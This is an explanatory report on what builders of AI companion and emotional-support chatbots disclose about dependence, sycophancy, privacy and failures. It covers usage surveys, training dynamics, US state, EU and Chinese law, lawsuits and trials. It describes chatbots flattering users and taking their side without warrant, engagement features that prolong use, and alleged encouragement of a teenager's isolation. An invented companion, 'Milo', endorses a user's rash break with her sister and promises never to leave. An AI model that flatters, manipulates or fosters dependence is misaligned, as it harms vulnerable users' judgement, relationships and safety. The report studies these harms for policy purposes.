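# Disclosing the limits of AI companion and emotional-support products: dependence, sycophancy, privacy and failures

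## Companion and emotional-support products, and what a limitation disclosure is

A companion product is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or character with whom the user has a continuing relationship. An emotional-support product is a chatbot that a company offers for comfort, personal advice or mental health help, or that many people use that way even if the company didn't intend it. Both can cause harm that a new user is unlikely to foresee. Users may come to depend on the chatbot too much, or it may agree with them when it should disagree. They may tell it secrets that others later read, or get a bad answer during a crisis. A limitation disclosure is the builder's own statement of what the product does badly, what harm it can do, and to whom. The builder is the company that offers the product to users, whether or not it trained the underlying AI model.

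Some of these products are dedicated companion apps, such as Replika. *Me Myself and AI* (2025), by the research group Autonomy, describes this type as an artificial persona, often with a human-like avatar, a personality the user can adjust and a long-term memory. Wellness and therapy-style apps, such as Wysa, have a narrower purpose. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, notes that they typically lead the user through structured steps, such as reflective prompts or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. General assistants such as ChatGPT were not originally designed to give emotional support, but people also talk to them about divorces and panic attacks.

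Among people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, general assistants are more widely used than companion apps. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of American adults in this group. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps. Statutes define "companion chatbot" differently, but a disclosure that appeared only in apps sold as companions would miss most of these users.

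### How many people use them this way

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten American adults ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% ever use one for companionship, based on a February 2026 survey. The share who seek support is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

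Much higher figures mostly come from surveys that asked broader questions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", but its definition includes anyone who used a language model to amuse themselves. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that a third of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes within a year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of regular users of language models used them for personal and emotional support.

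Estimates for teenagers vary even more. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, based on an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, reports that 12% got emotional support or advice from chatbots and 16% used them for casual conversation. The following March, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked 9- to 17-year-olds whether they had used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Among those who used AI, 37% had, rising to 48% at ages 16 and 17. About 13% did so at least weekly.

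The Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found still higher figures. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports that more than half of middle and high school students use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives a figure of nearly two-thirds, which also includes use as a companion. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would still be fine, which is use under stress but quite different from having an AI friend.

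*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. In the United States, roughly one adult in ten and one young adult in five have used AI this way. Among US teenagers, the share is between an eighth and well over a third, depending on whether the question is about getting support or about talking over feelings. Regular users are a much smaller group in every survey that measured frequency.

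### How the products work

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. To turn one into a companion, the builder puts a description of a character's name, history and manner of speaking before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The model then writes that character's next line. Some users of general assistants do something similar themselves. In the Elon survey, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and 19% had named it.

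The model's conversational style comes largely from a later stage of training, in which developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each reply a score. The developers then adjust the language model to write replies that score higher. If the raters tend to prefer replies that take their side, the reward model will tend to give those replies higher scores.

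Training can also exaggerate raters' preference for agreeable replies. Suppose raters prefer an agreeable reply to a candid one 60% of the time. In the usual formula, the probability of preferring one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores, so a 60% preference corresponds to a small difference of about 0.4. But the agreeable reply gets the higher score every time, so a model trained hard enough to get high scores will give it almost always, instead of six times in ten. Developers limit this effect by penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. They can also train against flattery directly, which is one reason measured rates of flattery differ between models.

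In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants held short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots that had the same instructions on tone and format. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to go on talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the affirming one, compared with the third expected from an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. The result bears on training only by analogy, because participants were choosing a conversation partner rather than rating replies for a developer. The analogy is closest where a company trains on the thumbs-up clicks of its ordinary users.

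Companion products provide memory by saving notes or passages from earlier conversations and inserting them into the text that the model reads next time. This is how a companion can bring up Tuesday's job interview on Thursday, since using a chatbot does not by itself teach the model anything about its user. It also leaves a written record of the user's private life on someone's servers. Memory presumably strengthens the user's bond with the companion, but a bond can start without it. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who talked to the affirming chatbot felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

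Builders earn money from subscriptions, from paid extras such as new outfits or voices for a character, and in some cases from advertising. Advertising and extras bring in more as people spend more time in the app. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however long people use the app, but people cancel if they have stopped opening it. Builders therefore have a reason to adopt engagement design, meaning features meant to make users stay longer, return more often or pay more. In the Elon survey, 27% of users said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking.

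### Attachment, emotional dependence and sycophancy

Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot. It is common and may or may not be harmful. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 36% of the AI companion users it surveyed feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. Emotional dependence is stronger. A dependent user needs the chatbot to cope, and either feels distress when it is absent or loses other relationships or activities. In the same survey, 24% said that they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". That is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether any of them are dependent, because people also miss things they can do without.

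Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when that is not warranted, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers have tested for quite different forms of sycophancy, including whether a model agrees with false factual claims, endorses what the user did in a quarrel, or fails to question how the user has framed a problem.

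An invented case has all three. At one in the morning, Ruth tells Milo, the character in her companion app, that her sister forgot her birthday and that she has decided never to speak to her sister again. Milo answers, "Good. She never deserved you." Ruth writes that Milo is the kindest person she knows. She adds that she skipped dinner with friends to talk to Milo, and that she couldn't sleep when the app went down on Sunday. Milo replies, "I'm not going anywhere."

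Ruth's affection for Milo is attachment, which might be harmless on its own. The skipped dinner and the sleepless Sunday are signs of emotional dependence. Milo's first answer is sycophancy because it endorses a permanent break based on one side of a story about one missed birthday. An equally warm reply without sycophancy could have acknowledged that being forgotten hurts and asked whether the sister knew.

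### Four kinds of statement

Builders make several sorts of statement about products like Milo, and public argument often runs them together under the word "disclosure".

An identity disclosure is a notice that the user is talking to an AI, such as "Milo is an AI character." A limitation disclosure would describe how Milo behaves, for instance that it tends to take the user's side in family quarrels. A disclosure of commercial interest describes what the builder stands to gain, such as the fact that it earns more when Ruth renews and that Milo's goodnight messages are meant to bring her back. Reporting goes to regulators or the public instead of to Ruth. For example, a builder might publish how many times in a year its crisis protocol was triggered. A crisis protocol is the procedure by which a product detects suicidal or self-harming users and directs them to help. Any of these disclosures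 becomes mandatory when a law or regulator requires the builder to make it.

A builder can do one of these well and neglect the others. Identity disclosure is the easiest and, for many adults, the least informative. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote that AI does not care about its user but is "good at making me feel like it does". That person would learn nothing from a "this is an AI" banner. The banner might do more for some of the 36% who agreed that AI cares about their well-being, though a person can know that Milo is software and still believe it cares.

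Disclosing a commercial interest changes how a user interprets behaviour she has already seen. Ruth will read "I missed you today" differently once she knows that someone wrote the feature to increase daily visits. Reporting won't reach her at one in the morning, but it helps her indirectly by letting outsiders check whether what the builder tells her is true.

### When a disclosure is honest

An honest disclosure must meet five independent conditions: it is true, it is specific to the product, it concerns something that would matter to the user's choice, it comes when the user can act on it, and neither the marketing nor the chatbot contradicts it.

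In surveys by Gallup, Common Sense Media and the Jed Foundation, young people who used AI more, or who turned to it for company or in distress, reported more loneliness or worse mental health. In each case the researchers warned that they could not tell whether AI use contributed to these problems or the problems led to AI use. A builder with no better evidence of its own therefore cannot truthfully say in a disclosure that its app makes people lonely or that it doesn't.

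A statement is specific only if it describes the current version of this product in terms that would be false of some other product. It matters only if it bears on a decision the user faces, such as whether to start, pay, rely on the advice or confide. In the Elon survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private. For people who confide in this way, a plain account of who can read the conversations could well change what they type. The timing condition requires that they see this account before they type, and a paragraph in the terms of service that Ruth accepted last spring does not help her now.

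Contradiction is the easiest failure to overlook, because the conflicting words appear outside the disclosure. Suppose Milo's builder accurately warns that it may change or withdraw the character at any time. Milo's "I'm not going anywhere" contradicts that warning, as would an advertisement promising a friend for life.

Several general assistants print a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the box where the user types. This is true of every language model, and the reminder has some value, since Common Sense Media found that only 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds know that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. But the line would also be true under a homework helper, a translation app or a tool for summarising contracts. Ruth cannot learn from it which mistakes Milo makes, how often, or in what sort of conversation. She would probably take "mistakes" to mean wrong facts, but Milo's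 answer about her sister got no checkable fact wrong. A sentence like "Milo often sides with you in arguments, even when you have told it only your half" would be more useful to her. It is specific, because it would be false of a chatbot that reliably asked for the other half. The builder can find out whether it is true of Milo only by testing Milo on quarrels in which the user is partly in the wrong.

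## What the law already requires builders to say

In the United States, specific disclosure duties for companion products come mainly from state law. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states that had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. All twelve require an identity disclosure and a crisis protocol. The laws differ in which products they cover, what they require for children, how often the notice must appear and who can sue, so a builder has to check those points state by state.

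### Which products the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243 and in force since 1 January 2026, applies to a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance because it can sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's companion law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025 and instead depends on what a system is designed to do. Under the definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters.

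Milo, Ruth's companion, would probably fall under both laws. It is less clear whether they cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. California exempts bots that serve only for customer service, productivity and similar tasks, but people also talk to general assistants about personal matters such as divorce. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California's definition may cover multipurpose assistants even if companionship isn't their main function. New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so the builder of a general assistant has a good argument that Article 47 does not apply. If courts accept that argument, New York won't require its notice on the products that most people use for emotional support.

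Oregon's definition has the same three elements as New York's, and Washington's resembles California's. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions that cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Summaries of these definitions can be misleading. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists "general virtual assistants" among Washington's exemptions, but the exemption Gluck quotes is for stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses, so the builder of a general assistant shouldn't rely on that exemption.

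Hawaii's law is also in force. Tobey and colleagues say the other nine laws take effect in 2027, with Oregon's and Washington's starting on 1 January. They include Connecticut's in that group, but published summaries disagree about when it takes effect. A builder with users in Connecticut should read the commencement clauses of the act itself and assume until then that the duties already apply.

### What the builder must know about its users

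Most of the twelve laws require more of the builder when the user is a minor, and these extra duties can depend on what the builder knows about the user's age. California's SB 243 protects a user whom the builder "knows" to be a minor. Oregon's law also applies when the builder has reason to believe the user is a minor. If a user tells Milo that she is dreading her tenth-grade chemistry test, the extra duties probably apply in Oregon, but in California the builder might still argue that it doesn't know her age. Washington's law also covers products directed at minors, whatever the builder knows about a particular user.

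New York's second chatbot law is the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), usually written S9051B. It prohibits a list of features for every user unless the builder has checked the user's age by an approved method and found that the user is an adult. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough, though the builder may accept a user's word that she is under 18. The builder must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't require government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous. From 1 January 2027, a builder that hasn't checked Ruth's age will have to treat her as a child if she lives in New York, even if she is 45.

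### What the notice must say, and how often

In California, a builder must tell adults that a chatbot is an AI only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If the words "AI character" always appear at the top of Milo's screen, the builder can argue that it doesn't have to give Ruth further notice. Oregon's condition is nearly the same.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) has no such condition and requires a clear notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The builder must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The notice must then appear at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Washington will require the notice at the start and every three hours for adults, and every hour for minors. Few conversations last three hours, so most adults will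 presumably see only the opening notice. There is experimental evidence on whether such notices affect the people who read them.

Washington also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or producing anything that conflicts with the notice. Honest disclosure requires that a chatbot not contradict its builder, and this rule makes that a legal duty, but only for statements about whether the chatbot is human. The builder would have a problem under this rule if Milo wrote "I'm a real person, Ruth", but not if it wrote "I'm not going anywhere", which doesn't conflict with a notice that Milo is an AI.

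For known minors, SB 243 requires the builder to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Oregon requires similar reminders. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also requires builders to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from using rewards or affirmations meant to maximise a minor's time in the app, or from sending messages that simulate loneliness when a minor tries to leave. Builders must also try to prevent material misrepresentations about the companion's capabilities, but this doesn't oblige them to volunteer accurate information about what the product does.

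SB 243 requires one statement that looks like a limitation disclosure. Every builder must tell users, in the app or wherever else they access the product, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The same warning is true of every companion chatbot, and a parent cannot learn from it which children are at risk or what might happen to them.

### Crisis protocols and reports

All twelve laws require the builder to detect users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to help. In several states, a builder may not offer the product without a protocol for doing this. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide a companion without a protocol, but does not require the builder to publish it. California, Oregon and Washington require publication. Oregon has the most demanding rules on the protocol's content, because the builder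 must draw on clinical best practice to decide what happens when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the first referral.

These three states also require builders to disclose how many crisis referrals their products make. From July 2027, builders in California must report the count each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Oregon requires an annual public report with a similar count, and Washington requires builders to post the figure on their website and inside the app. The count leaves out people whom the system failed to detect, so a product that made 400 referrals may have caught nearly every user in danger or missed most of them. To disclose how well its protocol worked, a builder would have to test it on conversations where the right answer was already known.

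### Who can enforce the companion laws

Under SB 243, a user who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can sue for an injunction, the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, and legal fees. Oregon allows similar suits, and its enacted law also sets fixed damages, although Gluck's overview attributes these only to California and Washington. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act, which lets individual consumers sue for actual damages (Mayer Brown, 2026).

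New York's Article 47 gives users no right to sue. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, Ruth could sue over a missing notice if the law required the notice and its absence injured her. New York always requires the notice, but there she could only complain to the attorney general.

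### New York and California restrict what chatbots do to children

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. It covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including general assistants, except products that serve a narrow purpose, such as customer service, and cannot talk about anything else. The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that builders may not provide to minors. One is any design feature that will "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others include outputs that imply a personal relationship, encourage secrecy or isolation, or express the chatbot's "personal opinions". The law also bans using health information or personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. A companion that asked a 15-year-old on Thursday about Tuesday's job interview would break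 that rule.

S9051B doesn't define sycophancy or set a threshold for it. A feature is unsafe if it produces sycophantic output "at any point" in an interaction. Under a literal reading, one undeserved compliment to a teenager is a violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000. Training tends to push models towards agreeable replies, and no known method removes the tendency entirely, so builders of any general chatbot would find this standard very hard to meet. The attorney general may issue rules, and how the standard applies in practice will depend largely on whether they include a way to measure sycophancy.

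California addressed the same problem through assessment and audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The act is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, and OpenAI supported it, as Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Its flattery clause is milder than New York's. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it requires "reasonable measures" to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The measures must also aim to prevent the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or telling a child that she needs to come back often.

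From July 2027, builders must assess in writing the risk of physical, psychological, privacy and other specified harms to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot in California. They must summarise their test results and explain their methods, then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they found. Independent auditors will check compliance from 2029, although companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

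The public will see little of this. Builders that admit children must publish a "high-level description" of their protective measures and a high-level summary of each audit. They can keep the risk assessment private, and any full audit report that reaches the attorney general is confidential. A builder might therefore document that its companion encourages anxious 14-year-olds to depend on it, reduce the problem somewhat, and lawfully describe its safeguards to the public without mentioning the remaining risk.

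One provision requires builders to warn a child whose account is linked to a parent's that the parent may receive an alert when the chatbot detects signs of danger. The warning must use words suited to the child's age, and the child receives it before deciding what to type.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's notices and break reminders for known minors and gives no later date for the deletion, so that change would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties start. A builder would be unwise to switch the reminders off during those six months, not least because other states require them. SB 243's statement about suitability for minors stays in place.

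### Therapy chatbots

Separate state laws apply to products that offer mental health care or appear to. Tobey and colleagues list eight states with such laws: Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Many of these laws prohibit a product from posing as a licensed professional. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that Illinois went further and barred AI systems from therapeutic communication with clients in therapy settings.

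Utah allows therapy chatbots under certain conditions. Its HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers a chatbot that holds conversations like those a person would have with a therapist, if the company presents it as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe it can. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user first gets access, when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. With narrow exceptions, the company may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type. If the chatbot recommends a product, it must label the recommendation as advertising and disclose any sponsorship. The company may not use the conversation to choose which advertisement to show.

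HB 452 also offers companies a legal defence, whose conditions come closer to limitation disclosure than any of the companion laws do. To qualify, a company must write a policy and file it with the state. The policy must set out the chatbot's intended purposes, abilities and limitations, and describe how the company tests for foreseeable harm, involves licensed therapists, and makes sure that users understand what the chatbot can and cannot do. A company that doesn't want the defence can give the AI notice without disclosing the limitations.

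### The European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. A company that supplies an AI system for direct interaction with people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, no later than the start of the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. As in California, this exception may exempt a product with a prominent AI label. National authorities enforce the article, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 50 requires nothing about dependence or sycophancy. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of age or disability where they cause significant harm, and a builder cannot satisfy that ban with a notice.

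China has addressed dependence much more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services in December 2025. Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to AI, repeat the reminder when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, and prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Providers would also need separate consent before training models on users' conversations. The current text may differ from the draft, so builders with users in China need to check it.

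### Deception and failure to warn

A builder can break the law by what it says or omits, even where no disclosure statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. State consumer-protection laws use similar tests.

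Suppose Milo's builder tests it and finds that it sides with the user in four quarrels out of five, whoever is at fault. An advertisement promising "a friend who always tells you the truth" would falsely reassure users. If the advertisement says that Milo "helps you through family conflict", each word may be defensible, but leaving out the test result could still mislead. If the builder says nothing at all, deception is harder to prove, because a regulator has to show what impression the silence created. Disclosing the result in the terms of service is unlikely to correct a misleading advertisement, since most users will see only the advertisement.

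In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, made this kind of argument about Replika in a complaint to the FTC. They alleged that the company had advertised mental health benefits without adequate evidence and had designed the product to make users emotionally dependent. Anyone can file such a complaint, and filing one does not prove its allegations. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to supply information. Its questions included how they inform users and parents about possible negative effects. The FTC opened the inquiry as a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

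In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT violated state consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The claim about adults matters for disclosure because the companion statutes give adults little beyond an identity notice and a crisis protocol. If the states win on that claim, builders will have reason to tell adults much more than those statutes require.

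Injured people or their families can sue a company under product liability law for failure to warn. They must generally show that the product posed a foreseeable risk, that a reasonable warning would have reduced it, that the company gave no adequate warning, and that the lack of one contributed to the injury. The last point is often hard to prove. If warnings can change what users think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them, a company can argue that a warning would have made no difference. Families therefore usually also claim that the design itself was defective, and a warning doesn't automatically defeat that claim.

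The best-known ruling so far came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI characters. The app displayed a warning that everything the characters said was made up. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including failure to warn. She held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the warning was adequate or whether the app had caused the death.

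Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's isolation and gave him information about suicide methods, and that the company failed to warn of the risks. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited circumventing its safeguards. It also cited a term in which users agree not to treat the output as their sole source of truth. That term concerns factual reliability, while the parents' complaint is largely about isolation and validation.

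### What the statutes require on each limitation

None of the four companion laws whose terms appear above (SB 243, Article 47 and the Oregon and Washington acts) requires a builder to tell adults that the product can foster dependence or tends to take the user's side. Tobey and colleagues list no such duty among the features all twelve laws share. Where statutes do address dependence and sycophancy, they mostly regulate how the product behaves towards minors. General privacy law, which the table omits, applies alongside all of these statutes.

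| Law and starting date | Identity disclosure | Dependence | Sycophancy | Privacy | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | If the chatbot could pass for human; always to known minors | Break reminders for known minors | Nothing | Nothing | "May not be suitable for some minors"; published crisis protocol and, from July 2027, referral counts |
| New York Article 47 (November 2025) | At the start, then every three hours | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Crisis protocol, with no duty to publish it |
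| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | If the chatbot could pass for human; always to minors | Minors: break reminders; limits on guilt messages and rewards | Minors: limits on affirmations meant to prolong use | Nothing | Published crisis protocol and referral count; minors: limits on false claims about capabilities |
| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | At the start, then every three hours; hourly for minors | Minors: limits on manipulative engagement | Minors: limits on excessive praise meant to build attachment | Nothing | Published crisis protocol and referral count |
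| New York S9051B (January 2027) | No notice; chatbots may not pose as human to minors | Minors: ban on simulated relationships and on encouraging isolation | Minors: ban on flattery or sycophancy | Minors: ban on reusing personal details from earlier sessions | Minors: ban on output that promotes self-harm |
| California SB 1119 (July 2027) | Repeated notice to minors | Minors: time limits; measures against encouraging reliance | Minors: measures against disproportionate flattery | Minors: limits on data use; warning that a parent may be alerted | Minors: private risk assessment; published safety policy; audit summary from 2029 |
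| Utah HB 452, therapy chatbots (May 2025) | Before first use, after a week's absence, and on request | Nothing | Nothing | Limits on selling or sharing what users type | Limitations, only as part of an optional legal defence |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | Unless obvious | Nothing | Nothing | Notice if the system reads emotions from face or voice | Nothing |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Yes | Reminders on signs of dependence and after two hours | Nothing specific | Separate consent for training on conversations | Human takeover in a suicide crisis |

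## Stating the risk of emotional dependence

The main companion laws don't require builders to warn adults about dependence. A builder that chooses to do so has to decide what the evidence supports, starting with whether anyone can measure dependence.

### Telling dependence from heavy use

Suppose Ruth spends two hours with Milo every night. The builder can see this in its logs, but the logs could look the same whether or not anything is wrong. She might be writing a detective story with him. She might be fond of him but sleep perfectly well when the app is down. Or she might be unable to get through an evening without him, which would be emotional dependence.

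Researchers mostly use questionnaires to distinguish attachment and emotional dependence from addictive or problematic use. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 companion users and treated attachment as separate from three signs taken from addiction research: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it to get the same effect) and withdrawal (stopping feels bad). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one scale for emotional dependence and another for problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life.

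These scales depend on people noticing and admitting what they do, and their scores are easy to misreport. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, gave 114 American adults a ten-item questionnaire about problematic use. Seven of them averaged above the midpoint of the five-point scale, and nobody averaged 4 or more. It would be wrong to call those seven people addicted, because a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis and the researchers had altered the original questionnaire, so no published cut-off applies.

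Another approach is to look for signs of dependence in conversations, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They read 114 conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for 14 signs of emotional overreliance and, separately, for harm arising from the relationship with the chatbot, such as distress or lost confidence. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%. The most common sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its past, and many builders would say companionship is the product's purpose. A builder that disclosed "63% of conversations show overreliance" would therefore be presenting attachment as harm.

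Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the signs automatically. At least one setup did well on 12 of the 14 signs. None did well at detecting users who said they no longer needed to talk to other people or users who returned compulsively, which are among the signs a builder would most want to catch. These two signs were also the rarest, with five examples of the first and one of the second, so the test is weak evidence of how well a detector could do with more data. Login times might reveal compulsive returning better than users' messages do.

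None of these methods would reliably show that Ruth skipped the dinner. To find that out, the builder would have to ask users what they have given up, and ask again some months later.

### What the trials found

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so later differences between them can show the effects of voice or topic.

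Those differences were small. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found lower emotional dependence with the expressive voice than with text (a regression coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06). The adjustment complicates these comparisons because time spent was partly a result of the assignment, as people talked with the voices for longer than they typed.

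The finding most relevant to a warning is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier (0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). Participants chose how long to use it, so this finding is only a correlation. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial offers little evidence about someone like Ruth. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could not detect any change during that week.

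Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group. Because every participant used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Princeton researchers Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who finished the 21-day study, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika group felt a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

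Four weeks later, the researchers followed up with participants, and 65 people in each group replied. Of these, 40 in the word-game group had played since the trial, while 14 in the Replika group had gone back to Replika. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the companion was not more habit-forming than the games. That counts against the idea that a few weeks with a companion will hook an ordinary adult. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, because the researchers paid these participants to use Replika. Continued use also isn't the same as dependence, since someone can do the crossword every day for years without needing it to cope.

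A builder can say that this trial found no overall harm to social health, but not that it showed companions are harmless. With about 78 people in each group, a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.45, which is close to medium, but it would miss a small effect of 0.2 about three times in four.

Suh and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, returning to participants in a trial by Chandra and colleagues. In that trial, 89 people used a general chatbot for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached but not measurably more dependent. A year later, the follow-up found no lasting difference between the groups on any outcome compared, including dependence and problematic use. It reached 114 of the original 149 people, and those it missed were more likely to have reported a mental health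 condition (74% against 47%), so it may have lost some of the people most at risk.

### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

Suppose Ruth's boyfriend leaves her in the second week of a month-long trial, and she gets lonelier and spends more evenings with Milo. The researchers would record heavy use and rising loneliness, although the break-up caused both. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't solve the problem, because the break-up came later.

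As the surveys of young people warned, loneliness could also lead to heavy use or heavy use to loneliness, or each could make the other worse.

Suh and colleagues found almost no correlation between loneliness in June 2024 and problematic use in August 2025 (r = 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Loneliness in August 2025 did correlate with problematic use at that time (r = 0.29). These results don't support the idea that lonely people are more likely to develop a problem later, but with 114 people, the true correlation between earlier loneliness and later problematic use could still be about 0.2.

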